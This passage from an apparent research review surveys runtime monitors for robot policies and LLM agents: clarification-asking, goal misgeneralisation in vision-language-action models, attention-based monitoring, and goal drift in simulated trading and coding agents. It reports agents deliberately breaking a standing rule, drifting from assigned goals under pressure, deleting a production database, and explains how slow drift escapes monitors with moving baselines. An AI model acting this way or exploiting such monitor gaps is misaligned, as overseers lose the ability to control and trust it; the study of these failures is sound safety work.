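The robot succeeded alone in 16 of the 20 runs, so a monitor that never asked for help would have scored 0.80. A perfect monitor, which asked only in the four failing runs and always in time, would have scored 1/1.2, or 0.83. The actual monitor scored lower than having no monitor at all. At most four of its eight alarms came in failing runs, so at least four came in runs that the robot completed by itself. By the same calculation, the monitor raised 14 alarms in 20 runs before any training on the towel task, and at least nine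 were unnecessary. These counts are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' remark that the monitor rarely interrupts successful behaviour.

The baselines did even worse. ThriftyDAgger's 0.513 for stacking after two rounds implies alarms in 19 of 20 runs. Across the 12 combinations of task and round, Reward-DAgger had the highest return nine times and Diff-DAgger three times. A low return may also be acceptable in practice. The formula gives failures and takeovers about equal weight when both are rare, but someone whose robot handles glass would gladly step in several times to prevent one breakage.

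### KnowNo and asking before acting

A robot can also ask before it moves. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, a system for robots whose plans come from a language model. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each letter.
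3. The system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Conformal calibration sets q, much as it set the alarm thresholds earlier. Each calibration example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, and q is a high quantile of these scores. The remaining options then include the correct one with at least the probability the user chose, even if the model's probabilities are poor.

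Suppose q is 0.8, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.2 to stay. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.05 to each of the other options. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had specified the plastic bowl, the model might have given it 0.92 and the metal bowl 0.05, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. A more cautious user might get a q of 0.96, which lowers the cut-off to 0.04, so the metal bowl would stay and the robot would ask even about the clear instruction.

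Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real arm that sorted toy food by a simulated user's preferences, only some of which were given to the language model. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it always followed the model's first choice. It asked for help in 92% of the trials. They made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the robot might ask much less often in ordinary use, but a guarantee can require this much help when the planner is often unsure.

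The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. Option E partly solves the problem of goals missing from the list, because the person can supply one that the model didn't generate. This works only if E stays in the set or the person rejects the options offered. If the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking.

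### Questions from language-model agents

Instructions to software agents leave just as much unsaid. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine the intended actions, so the same request can be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the red cup" and 0.4 to "whatever stands on the left" as the goal, its uncertainty is 0.97 bits. Asking which one the person meant would remove all of that uncertainty, while asking whether to be careful would remove none.

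Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether questions help language models find unstated goals. In one of their examples, a user tells a banking agent to pay the rent. The user expects a credit-card payment at the end of the month, but the agent pays at once from the current account and causes an overdraft. The agent did exactly what the user said, so a judge that reads only the request might approve the payment.

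The experiments used 500 planning problems from five standard domains. In each, the user had several goals but had told the robot only some of them. The user also held false beliefs about the robot's situation. The language model received the stated goals, the user's and the robot's views of the situation, and the plan the user expected, and had to name all of the user's goals. In the second experiment, it first wrote questions, which another language model answered playing the user. The table gives the share of problems in which the model named every goal and added no others.

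| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal in the blocks problems and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen also improved in the blocks problems but did worse in the other four domains. One reason is that the models inferred too much from the user's answers. In the rover problems, Qwen added goals the user didn't have in 5% of its answers when it asked no questions and in 34% when it did. The simulated user also sometimes listed the hidden goals, which made the task too easy, and sometimes gave false information, such as that the robot's list of goals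 was complete. A real user would make different mistakes, so these figures are a poor guide to how much asking a real person would help.

None of the models asked anything unless told to. Sikes and Sreedharan had requested an immediate answer in that experiment, which discourages questions, but other work also finds that agents judge badly when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents tasks with missing or contradictory requirements that become apparent only as the agent explores. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, even the strongest models achieved only a fraction of their performance with full information. Some never noticed the problem, and others recognised that they were unsure but still got the task wrong. Training that rewarded good questions taught a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better ones and complete more tasks.

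*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports more than 6,000 runs in which the experimenters supplied missing information at chosen points. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while details of the input data stayed useful until about halfway. After that, any clarification left agents worse off than never asking. However, the experiments measured whether the agent finished its task, and a late question can still be worthwhile if it stops a payment or a deletion.

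### Which departures each method can catch

Asking a question before acting helps when wrong-goal behaviour comes from an unclear instruction. If someone says "put the cup on the shelf" and there are two cups, KnowNo can ask which one before the arm moves. It can't help with a dropped cup, because nothing was unclear. It would also miss a policy that ignores a clear instruction, as π0.5 usually did in Jiang and colleagues' tests. A planner above such a policy could be certain of what the person wanted, so it would never ask.

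In the cleared-table example, KnowNo could ask for help before the robot lifts the first plate, because it checks for uncertainty at each planning step. It would ask if "stop" and "clear the plates" both seemed plausible, but not if the planner was confident that the person wanted the table cleared.

Alarms during a run work well for drops and stalls, but there is direct evidence that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an agent has the wrong goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do next.

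Trinh and colleagues tried five signals based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions. All of them improved performance, but the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It usually asked at the wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five, probably because some of those requests came early enough to matter. A detector of unusual features in the agent's network did only about as well as random asking.

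In a further experiment, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The system given the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The agent's features apparently contained little or no information about the coin, so no alarm based on them could respond to it.

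Reward-DAgger avoids that problem because Robometer takes the video and the instruction directly as input. Its training should keep the reading near 0 while the robot handles the blue cup, and a flat reading can trigger the long window. But that window takes 225 steps to fill, and a quick robot may have shelved the cup by then. If the reading instead rose as the arm approached both cups and then fell steadily once the arm grasped the blue one, the short window could react sooner. On the cleared table, the reading might level off once the red cup was on the shelf, so the robot could work on the plates for about 11 seconds before asking for help. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for either kind of run.

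## Whether skilled pursuit of the wrong goal leaves a trace

A robot that skilfully shelves the blue cup when asked to shelve the red one moves just like a robot that was asked to shelve the blue one. A score based only on movement must therefore be the same for both runs, even though only the second robot did what it was asked.

Scores for uncertainty or unfamiliarity may not separate the two robots either, because the movement is well practised. But the robots received different instructions, and that difference may show up in the processing that turns the instruction into motor commands. Even if it doesn't, a monitor can compare the object in the gripper with the object named in the instruction.

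Reinforcement-learning researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) applied the term to an agent that keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Its main example was a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the error much rarer. The score can hide the error, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent of this kind got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

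### Same scene, different request

Jiang and colleagues studied this question in robots by changing only one word of the instruction. For example, in a scene where the robot had learned to put the ketchup in a basket, they asked for the milk. Every substitute object was visible and within reach, and in simulation every one also appeared in the training data. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table shows how often each policy made a committed attempt at an object and how often it completed the task with that object.

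| Policy and setting | Tried requested object | Completed | Tried original object | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

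On the real robot, both policies completed more than 90% of their attempts at the wrong object, so a detector of drops and stalls would have found little. In simulation, π0.5 completed 80% of its attempts at the original object, compared with a 98.2% success rate in ordinary runs on the same benchmark. The conflicting instruction seems to have made it clumsier, which is a trace of a kind, but this trace doesn't appear in the 80% of attempts that went smoothly.

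The policies did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. They also decoded each policy's planned actions from its intermediate layers, using one successful run per model. Naming another visible object changed these actions more than naming an absent object did, but less than a random sentence did. The new word therefore changed the planned actions without directing them towards the new object.

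Linear probes recovered the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T almost perfectly, even though the robots rarely went for it. Each probe's input was the average activation over the words of the instruction, so it contained the object's name almost directly. Jiang and colleagues note that accurate decoding doesn't show that the policy uses the information. A monitor that compared the object decoded this way with the one named in the instruction would find a match in nearly every run where the robot pursued the wrong goal.

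Attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input, was a more promising clue. When the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then grasped. This single example doesn't show that the attention caused the error, but it suggests that a monitor should check which object the policy is attending to as well as which word it has encoded.

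### Why the wrong action is so fluent

*APT* explains why a policy can ignore an instruction and still act with confidence. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H be entropy. Most training scenes come with only one instruction, so the image nearly gives the instruction away, and H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

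Both differences equal the information that the action and the instruction share once the image is known. The left-hand side is also the most that using the instruction can reduce a policy's training loss. A policy that uses only the image therefore does almost as well as one that also uses the instruction, and training can easily settle on the image-only policy.

There is no reason to expect such a policy to become uncertain when someone asks for the milk, because it was never choosing between milk and ketchup. In LIBERO-Goal, by contrast, all ten tasks start from the same image, so the instruction initially carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information that the image can't supply. This is consistent with π0.5's performance collapsing on this benchmark when it received random sentences.

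A small real-robot experiment in *APT* shows these errors. The robot received two jobs in one prompt, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then putting a pepper on a plate. π0.5 had succeeded in 16 of 20 runs when given the storage job alone, but it failed all 20 runs of the combined prompt, each time because it didn't follow the instruction. In 12 runs it did the wrong job or switched at the wrong time, and in 8 it confused the objects. It typically tried to put everything into the box. The APT policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, and only one of its seven failures was physical.

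*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found nearly the opposite. π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures of the policies compared, and it failed mostly in execution. The mix of failures probably depends on how far the test is from the training data. In the simulated pick-and-place tests in *APT*, π0.5 followed the instruction in 98% of runs with familiar objects and completed 84%. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it followed the instruction in 62% of runs and completed 50%. If it followed the instruction in every run it completed, then not following the instruction accounts for 2 of the 16 points it lost in the familiar tests and 38 of the 50 it lost in the unfamiliar ones. Developers who validate a monitor on familiar tasks may therefore test it on very few wrong-goal runs.

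### Monitors on wrong-goal runs

Srivastava and Aqlan compared several monitors on their forbidden-task runs. OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. The uncertainty monitor flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs and 19% of the stalls, so it hardly distinguished the two. A probe for task success, set to flag predicted success at the forbidden task, caught 7% of the forbidden runs.

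They also built a goal probe. It reads the activations at the point where the policy starts to produce its action and assigns a probability p(k) to each possible outcome k, meaning one of the ten tasks or a stall. If A is the set of outcomes that the instruction allows, the score is

sₜ = max over k not in A of log p(k) − max over k in A of log p(k)

The score is positive when the instruction rules out the most likely outcome. An alarm requires a high score for ten steps in a row.

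The goal probe flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but it also flagged all 25 stalled runs, which counted as compliant. It treated "do not put the bowl on the stove" much like "put the bowl on the stove". Srivastava and Aqlan note that searching the instruction for the word "not" would have worked as well.

A second, more informative experiment changed the instruction during the run, switching between two tasks that involve the same object. Of 285 runs, OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35%, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23, of which 17 lasted long enough to score. The table gives AUROC against compliant runs, first for those 17 runs and then for every run that ignored the change, compared only with runs of the same pair of tasks.

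| Monitor | Wrong task completed | Change ignored, same task pair |
|---|---|---|
| Goal probe, last layer | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Separate probe on camera image and instruction | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Probe on positions of objects and gripper | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Success probe | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Policy uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The three monitors that did best on the wrong-task runs all estimate where the robot is heading and compare that with what the instruction allows. One of them uses only positions from the simulator, so positions are enough to show the trace when the monitor can compare them with the instruction. Reading the policy's activations gave no detectable advantage over reading the image and the instruction separately.

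A probe's performance also depends on where it is applied. The goal probe performed much better at the last layer than at layer 4. When Srivastava and Aqlan replaced the activations at the instruction words with those from another task, the robot's first action changed almost completely at layer 8 but very little from layer 16 on. By then, most of the control over the action had moved to the position the goal probe reads. This may explain why Jiang and colleagues' probes, which read the instruction words, recovered the request but not the behaviour.

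The evidence is thin because it comes from one model in one simulated scene, and the wrong-task column is based on 17 runs. Some pairs of tasks were also much easier to switch between than others. A rule that used only the pair and the time of the switch reached an AUROC of 0.96 over all runs, slightly above the goal probe's 0.94. Within pairs, the goal probe did better than this rule, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.26.

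### Attention to objects

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a monitor around the clue in the sauce example. OGAM stands for Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring. Each time the policy chooses an action, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes the policy's attention to each patch of the camera image, weighted by how strongly the patch influences the action.
2. It adds up the attention on each object. If a_p is the attention on patch p and c_{p,o} is the fraction of the patch that object o covers, the object's share is s_o = Σ_p a_p c_{p,o}.
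3. It groups the shares by role: the objects named in the instruction (u), the strongest unnamed competitor (m), all other objects (r) and the gripper (g). It then takes square roots, so that one large share doesn't swamp the rest.

Suppose the instruction is "put the red cup on the shelf". If the red cup and the shelf together receive 25% of the attention and the blue cup receives 40%, then u is 0.25 and m is 0.40. If the robot were reaching for the red cup, u would normally be higher than m. The objects' outlines and names come from the simulator or from separate vision models, so they can be correct even when the policy has confused the two cups. Because the roles are the same in every task, OGAM can compare runs with different objects.

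### Dynamic time warping

Attention normally moves during a task, for example from the cup to the shelf, so OGAM compares the whole sequence of attention with that of a successful run. It uses dynamic time warping, which lets one moment in either run match several in the other, as long as the order stays the same. This avoids penalising a robot merely for being slow, as a step-by-step comparison would.

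Let c(i, j) be the difference between the new run at moment i and the reference at moment j, added up over the four roles. The lowest total cost of matching the first i moments of the run to the first j of the reference is

D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min { D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }

The three options advance the run, the reference or both. If the reference has M moments, OGAM computes two scores at time k:

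on-track = min over j of D(k, j)/(k + j)

completion = min over i ≤ k of D(i, M)/(i + M)

The on-track score compares the run so far with the opening part of the reference that fits it best. The completion score measures whether the full sequence has appeared yet. Both scores are low when the run is going well.

In a toy example, the reference has two moments, with attention on the gripper and then on the cup, and every mismatch has a penalty of 1.

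| Attention in the new run | On-track | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| gripper, gripper, cup | 0 | 0 |
| gripper, gripper, gripper | 0 | 0.20 |
| gripper, plate, plate | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The slow run incurs no penalty. The stalled run follows the sequence but never completes it, while the run that turns to the plate departs from the sequence immediately.

OGAM subtracts from each score the average for successful runs of the task at the same moment. It stops the robot if either difference stays above q·s(k) for three seconds, where s(k) is the spread among successful runs. It ignores the first two seconds, when attention is often diffuse, so it can't stop the robot before five seconds. For each successful run, Darwish and colleagues found the smallest q that would not have stopped it, then chose q from the ranking of these values to aim for 5% false stops. They used the same runs to estimate the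 averages and the spread, so the usual conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

### How OGAM compares with other monitors

Darwish and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks), UniVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. All four policies completed all ten tasks with the standard instructions. Each policy then received 13 rewordings of each instruction, with the meaning and starting scene unchanged. Success fell to 48% for OpenVLA, 81% for UniVLA, 88% for OpenVLA-OFT and 92% for π0.5. Since the simulation was deterministic, the wording alone caused every failure.

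OGAM stopped 87–100% of each policy's failed runs and 3–5% of the successful ones. Darwish and colleagues also applied the same stop rule, calibrated the same way, to other signals, including policy uncertainty (as in FIPER), action consistency (as in Sentinel), and a hidden-state probe (as in SAFE). Only the probe learned from failures. The table gives the share of failed runs that each signal stopped, again with 3–5% false stops.

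| Signal | OpenVLA (67 failures) | OpenVLA-OFT (15) | UniVLA (25) | π0.5 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Robot's actions, with time warping | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden-state probe | 73% | 100% | 80% | 82% |
| Action consistency | – | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Policy uncertainty | 15% | – | 60% | 91% |
| Attention on named objects only | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |

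OGAM was the only signal to reach 87% on all four policies. Some of the differences amount to very few runs, since one failed run of π0.5 is worth nine percentage points. Of the 118 failures, OGAM stopped 106. Using time warping to compare the robot's actions with a successful run of the requested task stopped about 96. This second method doesn't use the policy's internals, so the robot's movements alone seem to be enough to catch most departures. Policy uncertainty did worst on OpenVLA, which supplied more than half of the failures.

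Removing time warping hurt OGAM too, cutting detection on UniVLA from 96% to 60%. Each of the two scores missed failures that the other caught. On OpenVLA, the on-track score alone stopped 63% of failures and the completion score alone 72%.

These figures don't show how well OGAM detects wrong-goal behaviour, because Darwish and colleagues pooled all kinds of failure. They illustrate one wrong-goal failure, in which OpenVLA's attention shifted from the bowl and drawer it was supposed to handle to a plate. OGAM stopped that run after five seconds, which prevented 15 more seconds of handling the wrong object. Other failures may have been stalls. All failed runs continued to the 20-second limit and successful ones ended early, so elapsed time could account for some of the detections, and the comparison includes no baseline that uses only elapsed time. Such a baseline could hardly have matched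 OGAM on π0.5, where half of the detected failures triggered a stop within 5.0 seconds, the earliest the rule allows. For the other three policies, the median stop came between 9.6 and 11.5 seconds, by which time a fast robot may have finished handling the wrong object.

### New instructions

A second set of tests produced many more wrong-goal runs. Darwish and colleagues combined verbs and objects from one LIBERO-Goal scene into 87 instructions outside the benchmark's tasks. A language model classed 24 of them as feasible, and people who judged the instructions without seeing the model's labels agreed with it on 85% of the 87. None of the four policies completed any of the 24 feasible instructions.

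OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted a task from its training in 17 of the 24 feasible cases, and in 43 of all 87. For example, when an instruction mentioned the plate, it handled the bowl, as in the training task of putting the bowl on the plate. Some substitutions were dangerous. In response to "put the rack in the stove", it switched the stove on and left it.

OGAM rejected all 87 runs, but none of them succeeded, so the test can't show whether OGAM would accept a correct run or would reject every new instruction. The distribution of attention early in each run provides better evidence. In the 23 runs where OpenVLA engaged with the most relevant named object, that object's median share of early attention was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other runs, and this share separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.79.

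OGAM is most limited where policies are least reliable, because it needs a successful run as a reference. That run must involve the same type of action and, ideally, the same objects. For a new combination of objects, OGAM can use the nearest match, but the 87 instructions didn't fairly test whether this works. Someone teaching a robot a new task could perhaps supply a reference by steering the robot through it, but that run wouldn't include the policy's attention. They would have to run the policy on the recorded images, and the resulting attention might not resemble that from one of the policy's own successful runs.

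In most of the failures that OGAM missed, the robot attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. Consistency and uncertainty scores have almost the opposite weakness, so the two kinds of monitor might work well together. All the tests so far have been in simulation, mostly with perfect outlines of the objects. With outlines from vision models, detection fell by at most five points, but those models merged the cabinet's three drawers and its body into one object. OGAM therefore couldn't distinguish a robot opening the wrong drawer from one opening the right drawer.

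Even when an alarm is correct, telling the robot what went wrong may not help. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran 390 failed attempts by three VLAs. A plain retry succeeded 28.2% of the time. Adding a written correction specific to the failure lowered that to 12.8%, and adding the opposite of that correction lowered it to 11.8%. Most of these failures probably weren't wrong-goal runs, but the result gives little reason to expect that a robot reaching for the blue cup will change course when told to, so stopping it and taking over is safer.

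### A test with matched runs

Uncertainty performed poorly in these experiments. It can catch a policy that is confused by a new wording, as it did with π0.5, but it has little to detect when a policy confidently substitutes a familiar task. Action consistency did well on the reworded instructions, though nobody has reported its results on competent substitutions alone. The signals that performed best link the behaviour to the request through the robot's position, its movements, the camera image or the objects it attends to. Late activations can do the same, but only if the policy represents the distinction, which the CoinRun agent of Trinh and colleagues apparently did not.

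The experiment of Jiang and colleagues, which would suit the progress probe, could also test the other monitors, because it allows two natural comparisons. Say that the scene normally goes with the ketchup, someone asks for the milk, and the robot takes the ketchup anyway:

- In the first comparison, someone asks for the ketchup and the robot takes it. The movement is the same and only the instruction differs, so a monitor that looks only at the movement should score about 0.5.
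- In the second, someone asks for the milk and the robot does take the milk. Now the instruction is the same, and a monitor that has merely learned to distrust unusual requests should score about 0.5.

A useful monitor has to rank the wrong runs above both groups before the gripper closes. Collecting 50 runs for the second group would take about 435 attempts, because π0.5 completed the substituted request in 11.5% of trials in simulation.

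If uncertainty or consistency scored well above 0.5 in the first comparison, that would show that skilled errors leave a trace in the policy's behaviour, perhaps the same clumsiness that lowered π0.5's completion rate. Developers would have a reason to give monitors access to the network if a probe on its activations beat a judge that had only the video and the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan found no such advantage, but they had only 17 cases in which the policy completed the wrong task.

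## Whether single actions are enough to judge

When someone asks for the milk and the robot takes the ketchup, a monitor with access to the request can detect the error from that grasp alone. Clearing a table is harder to monitor because whether lifting a plate is correct depends on what the robot has already done.

Some monitors approve or block each action as the agent proposes it. Task Shield does this, and so does the classifier that screens commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Others, such as AlignmentCheck, look for a change of goal in the record of the run. The case for judging whole runs is that an agent can lose the person's intent gradually. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) argues that goal drift is hard to catch in real time because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

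### Drift and refinement

An agent with a broad task has to choose its own intermediate steps, so a monitor can't treat every new activity as drift. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines task drift as a shift in the agent's governing objective that no authorised person approved. In the paper's example, an agent fixing a login bug also updates a related security library, which is refinement because the update still serves the fix. If the agent starts optimising unrelated database queries instead, it has drifted.

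A single action can also go wrong while the agent's objective stays the same. An agent told to free up storage might delete the production database to do so, even though the task never authorised the deletion.

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), Siu and colleagues write the two checks as functions. If o₀ is the objective in the user's original request, then

H_run(run so far, o₀) = 1 if the run as a whole serves o₀, and 0 otherwise

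H_action(next action, run so far, o₀) = 1 if the action serves o₀, and 0 otherwise

An agent is secure only if both functions equal 1 and it meets conditions on who gave the instruction and where data may go. These functions are ideals that a real monitor can only approximate, for example by using a language model as a judge.

The function for a single action already takes the run up to that point as input. A perfect version would therefore reject the first plate, because its input would show that the red cup was on the shelf. It could still miss some problems that arise only from a combination of actions. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a code repository and later open the whole repository to every user. Each step can serve the task, but together they expose the file.

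The line between refinement and drift is not always clear. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that should order ingredients but also adds a skillet to the basket because the recipe recommends one. They count this as drift because the user didn't authorise the expense, though a user without a pan might have welcomed it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift an open challenge and finds no standard criterion for doing so.

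### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated stock market. A language model managed a portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Each stock served one goal or the other. News articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders then pushed the agent towards the other goal, without directly instructing it to change. Once it strayed, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

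The main score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal, measured in the baseline run (b) and under pressure (e). If the share falls from 80% in the baseline run to 60% under pressure, drift is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer fit its goal.

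Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first and switch to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64. Failing to sell was generally a more serious problem than buying the wrong stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of the old ones as the first phase lengthened.

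The agents most likely drifted because they copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, drift was usually much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. They also advise against using the test to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

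### Taking over a run that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a different score. If A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that serve the rival goal and B the total budget, drift at time t is

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Aₜ − Mₜ)/Bₜ

With 70% of the budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When all the money is invested, drift equals the share in the wrong stocks. The earlier score accumulated purchases over the run, but this one describes the current portfolio, so an agent that sells its wrong holdings can return to 0.

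Between December 2025 and February 2026, Menon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or close to zero drift during 30 steps of pressure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Several models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. All the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have changed the results.

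One transcript shows that an agent can correctly state its goal and still fail to act on it. Qwen3-235B had reached the point where it should switch its goal from low emissions to profit. It wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two poorly performing stocks "prime candidates for sale", but kept both because it had no explicit order to sell them.

Some of the apparent drift came from the prompt. Menon and colleagues had added a line saying that existing investments were part of the budget and that the agent could sell them. GPT-5-mini consistently aligned its whole portfolio with the goal when the prompt included this line, but often failed to when it didn't. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. An agent that keeps old stocks under the vaguer prompt may have understood "budget" to mean only new money.

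The effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, under pressure to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of possible ordering errors that the queue contained. After taking over a drifted run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The score measures departure from the instruction, so putting a sicker uninsured patient ahead of an insured one counted as drift whether or not the instruction was a good one.

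### What a monitor would have seen

Neither trading study tested a runtime monitor, but the transcripts include a purchase that a judge could have flagged by comparing it with the prompt. The goal in that run was profit, and GPT-4o-mini identified the stock with the highest expected growth but then bought a greener one because of the criticism the fund had received.

Failures to sell are different, because a system that approves or blocks proposed actions can't catch a sale that was never proposed. Suppose an agent correctly spends 32 equal quarterly budgets on low-emission stocks, then switches to profit and spends the next ten correctly, but never sells anything. If prices don't change, 32 of the 42 budgets are still in the wrong stocks, and drift is 0.76. All ten new purchases would pass a check on single actions, but a check on the whole portfolio would show the problem in the first quarter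 after the switch.

Asking the agent about its goal wouldn't reliably help either. In tests by Arike and colleagues, the goals that agents stated at the end of a run largely matched their drift scores, but several of the newer models named the right goal while holding the wrong stocks.

Gradual drift can consist of violations that are each easy to see. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 requests in a row, working with code that contained comments opposing the rule. In one setting, the rule was to save time by using cached login information instead of checking it again. According to a language-model judge, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke this rule in none of its ten runs at the start and in all ten by the ninth request.

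Saebo and colleagues could detect violations by searching the new code for a text pattern. The probability that the agent would break the rule changed gradually. Checking only the first few requests would have missed the change, but checking every request against the rule would have caught it.

### Fixed and moving references

A monitor also needs a baseline to compare the agent with. If that baseline is the agent's recent behaviour, slow drift may shift the baseline too and go undetected. This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of these studies tested it.

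Suppose the trading agent moves one percentage point of its portfolio into the wrong stocks at every step, and a monitor raises an alarm when the share in those stocks is more than 10 points above a baseline. If the baseline is the average of the previous ten steps, the difference never exceeds 5.5 points, so the monitor raises no alarm even after 60 steps, when 60% of the money is in the wrong stocks. A monitor that uses the original goal as its baseline raises an alarm at step 11. Inherited drift would be even harder for the first monitor to detect, because its baseline would include the drift from the start.

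Averaging is harmless if the reference stays fixed. AgentTether smooths its scores over recent steps, but it measures each one against the original task, so a slow departure still raises the average.

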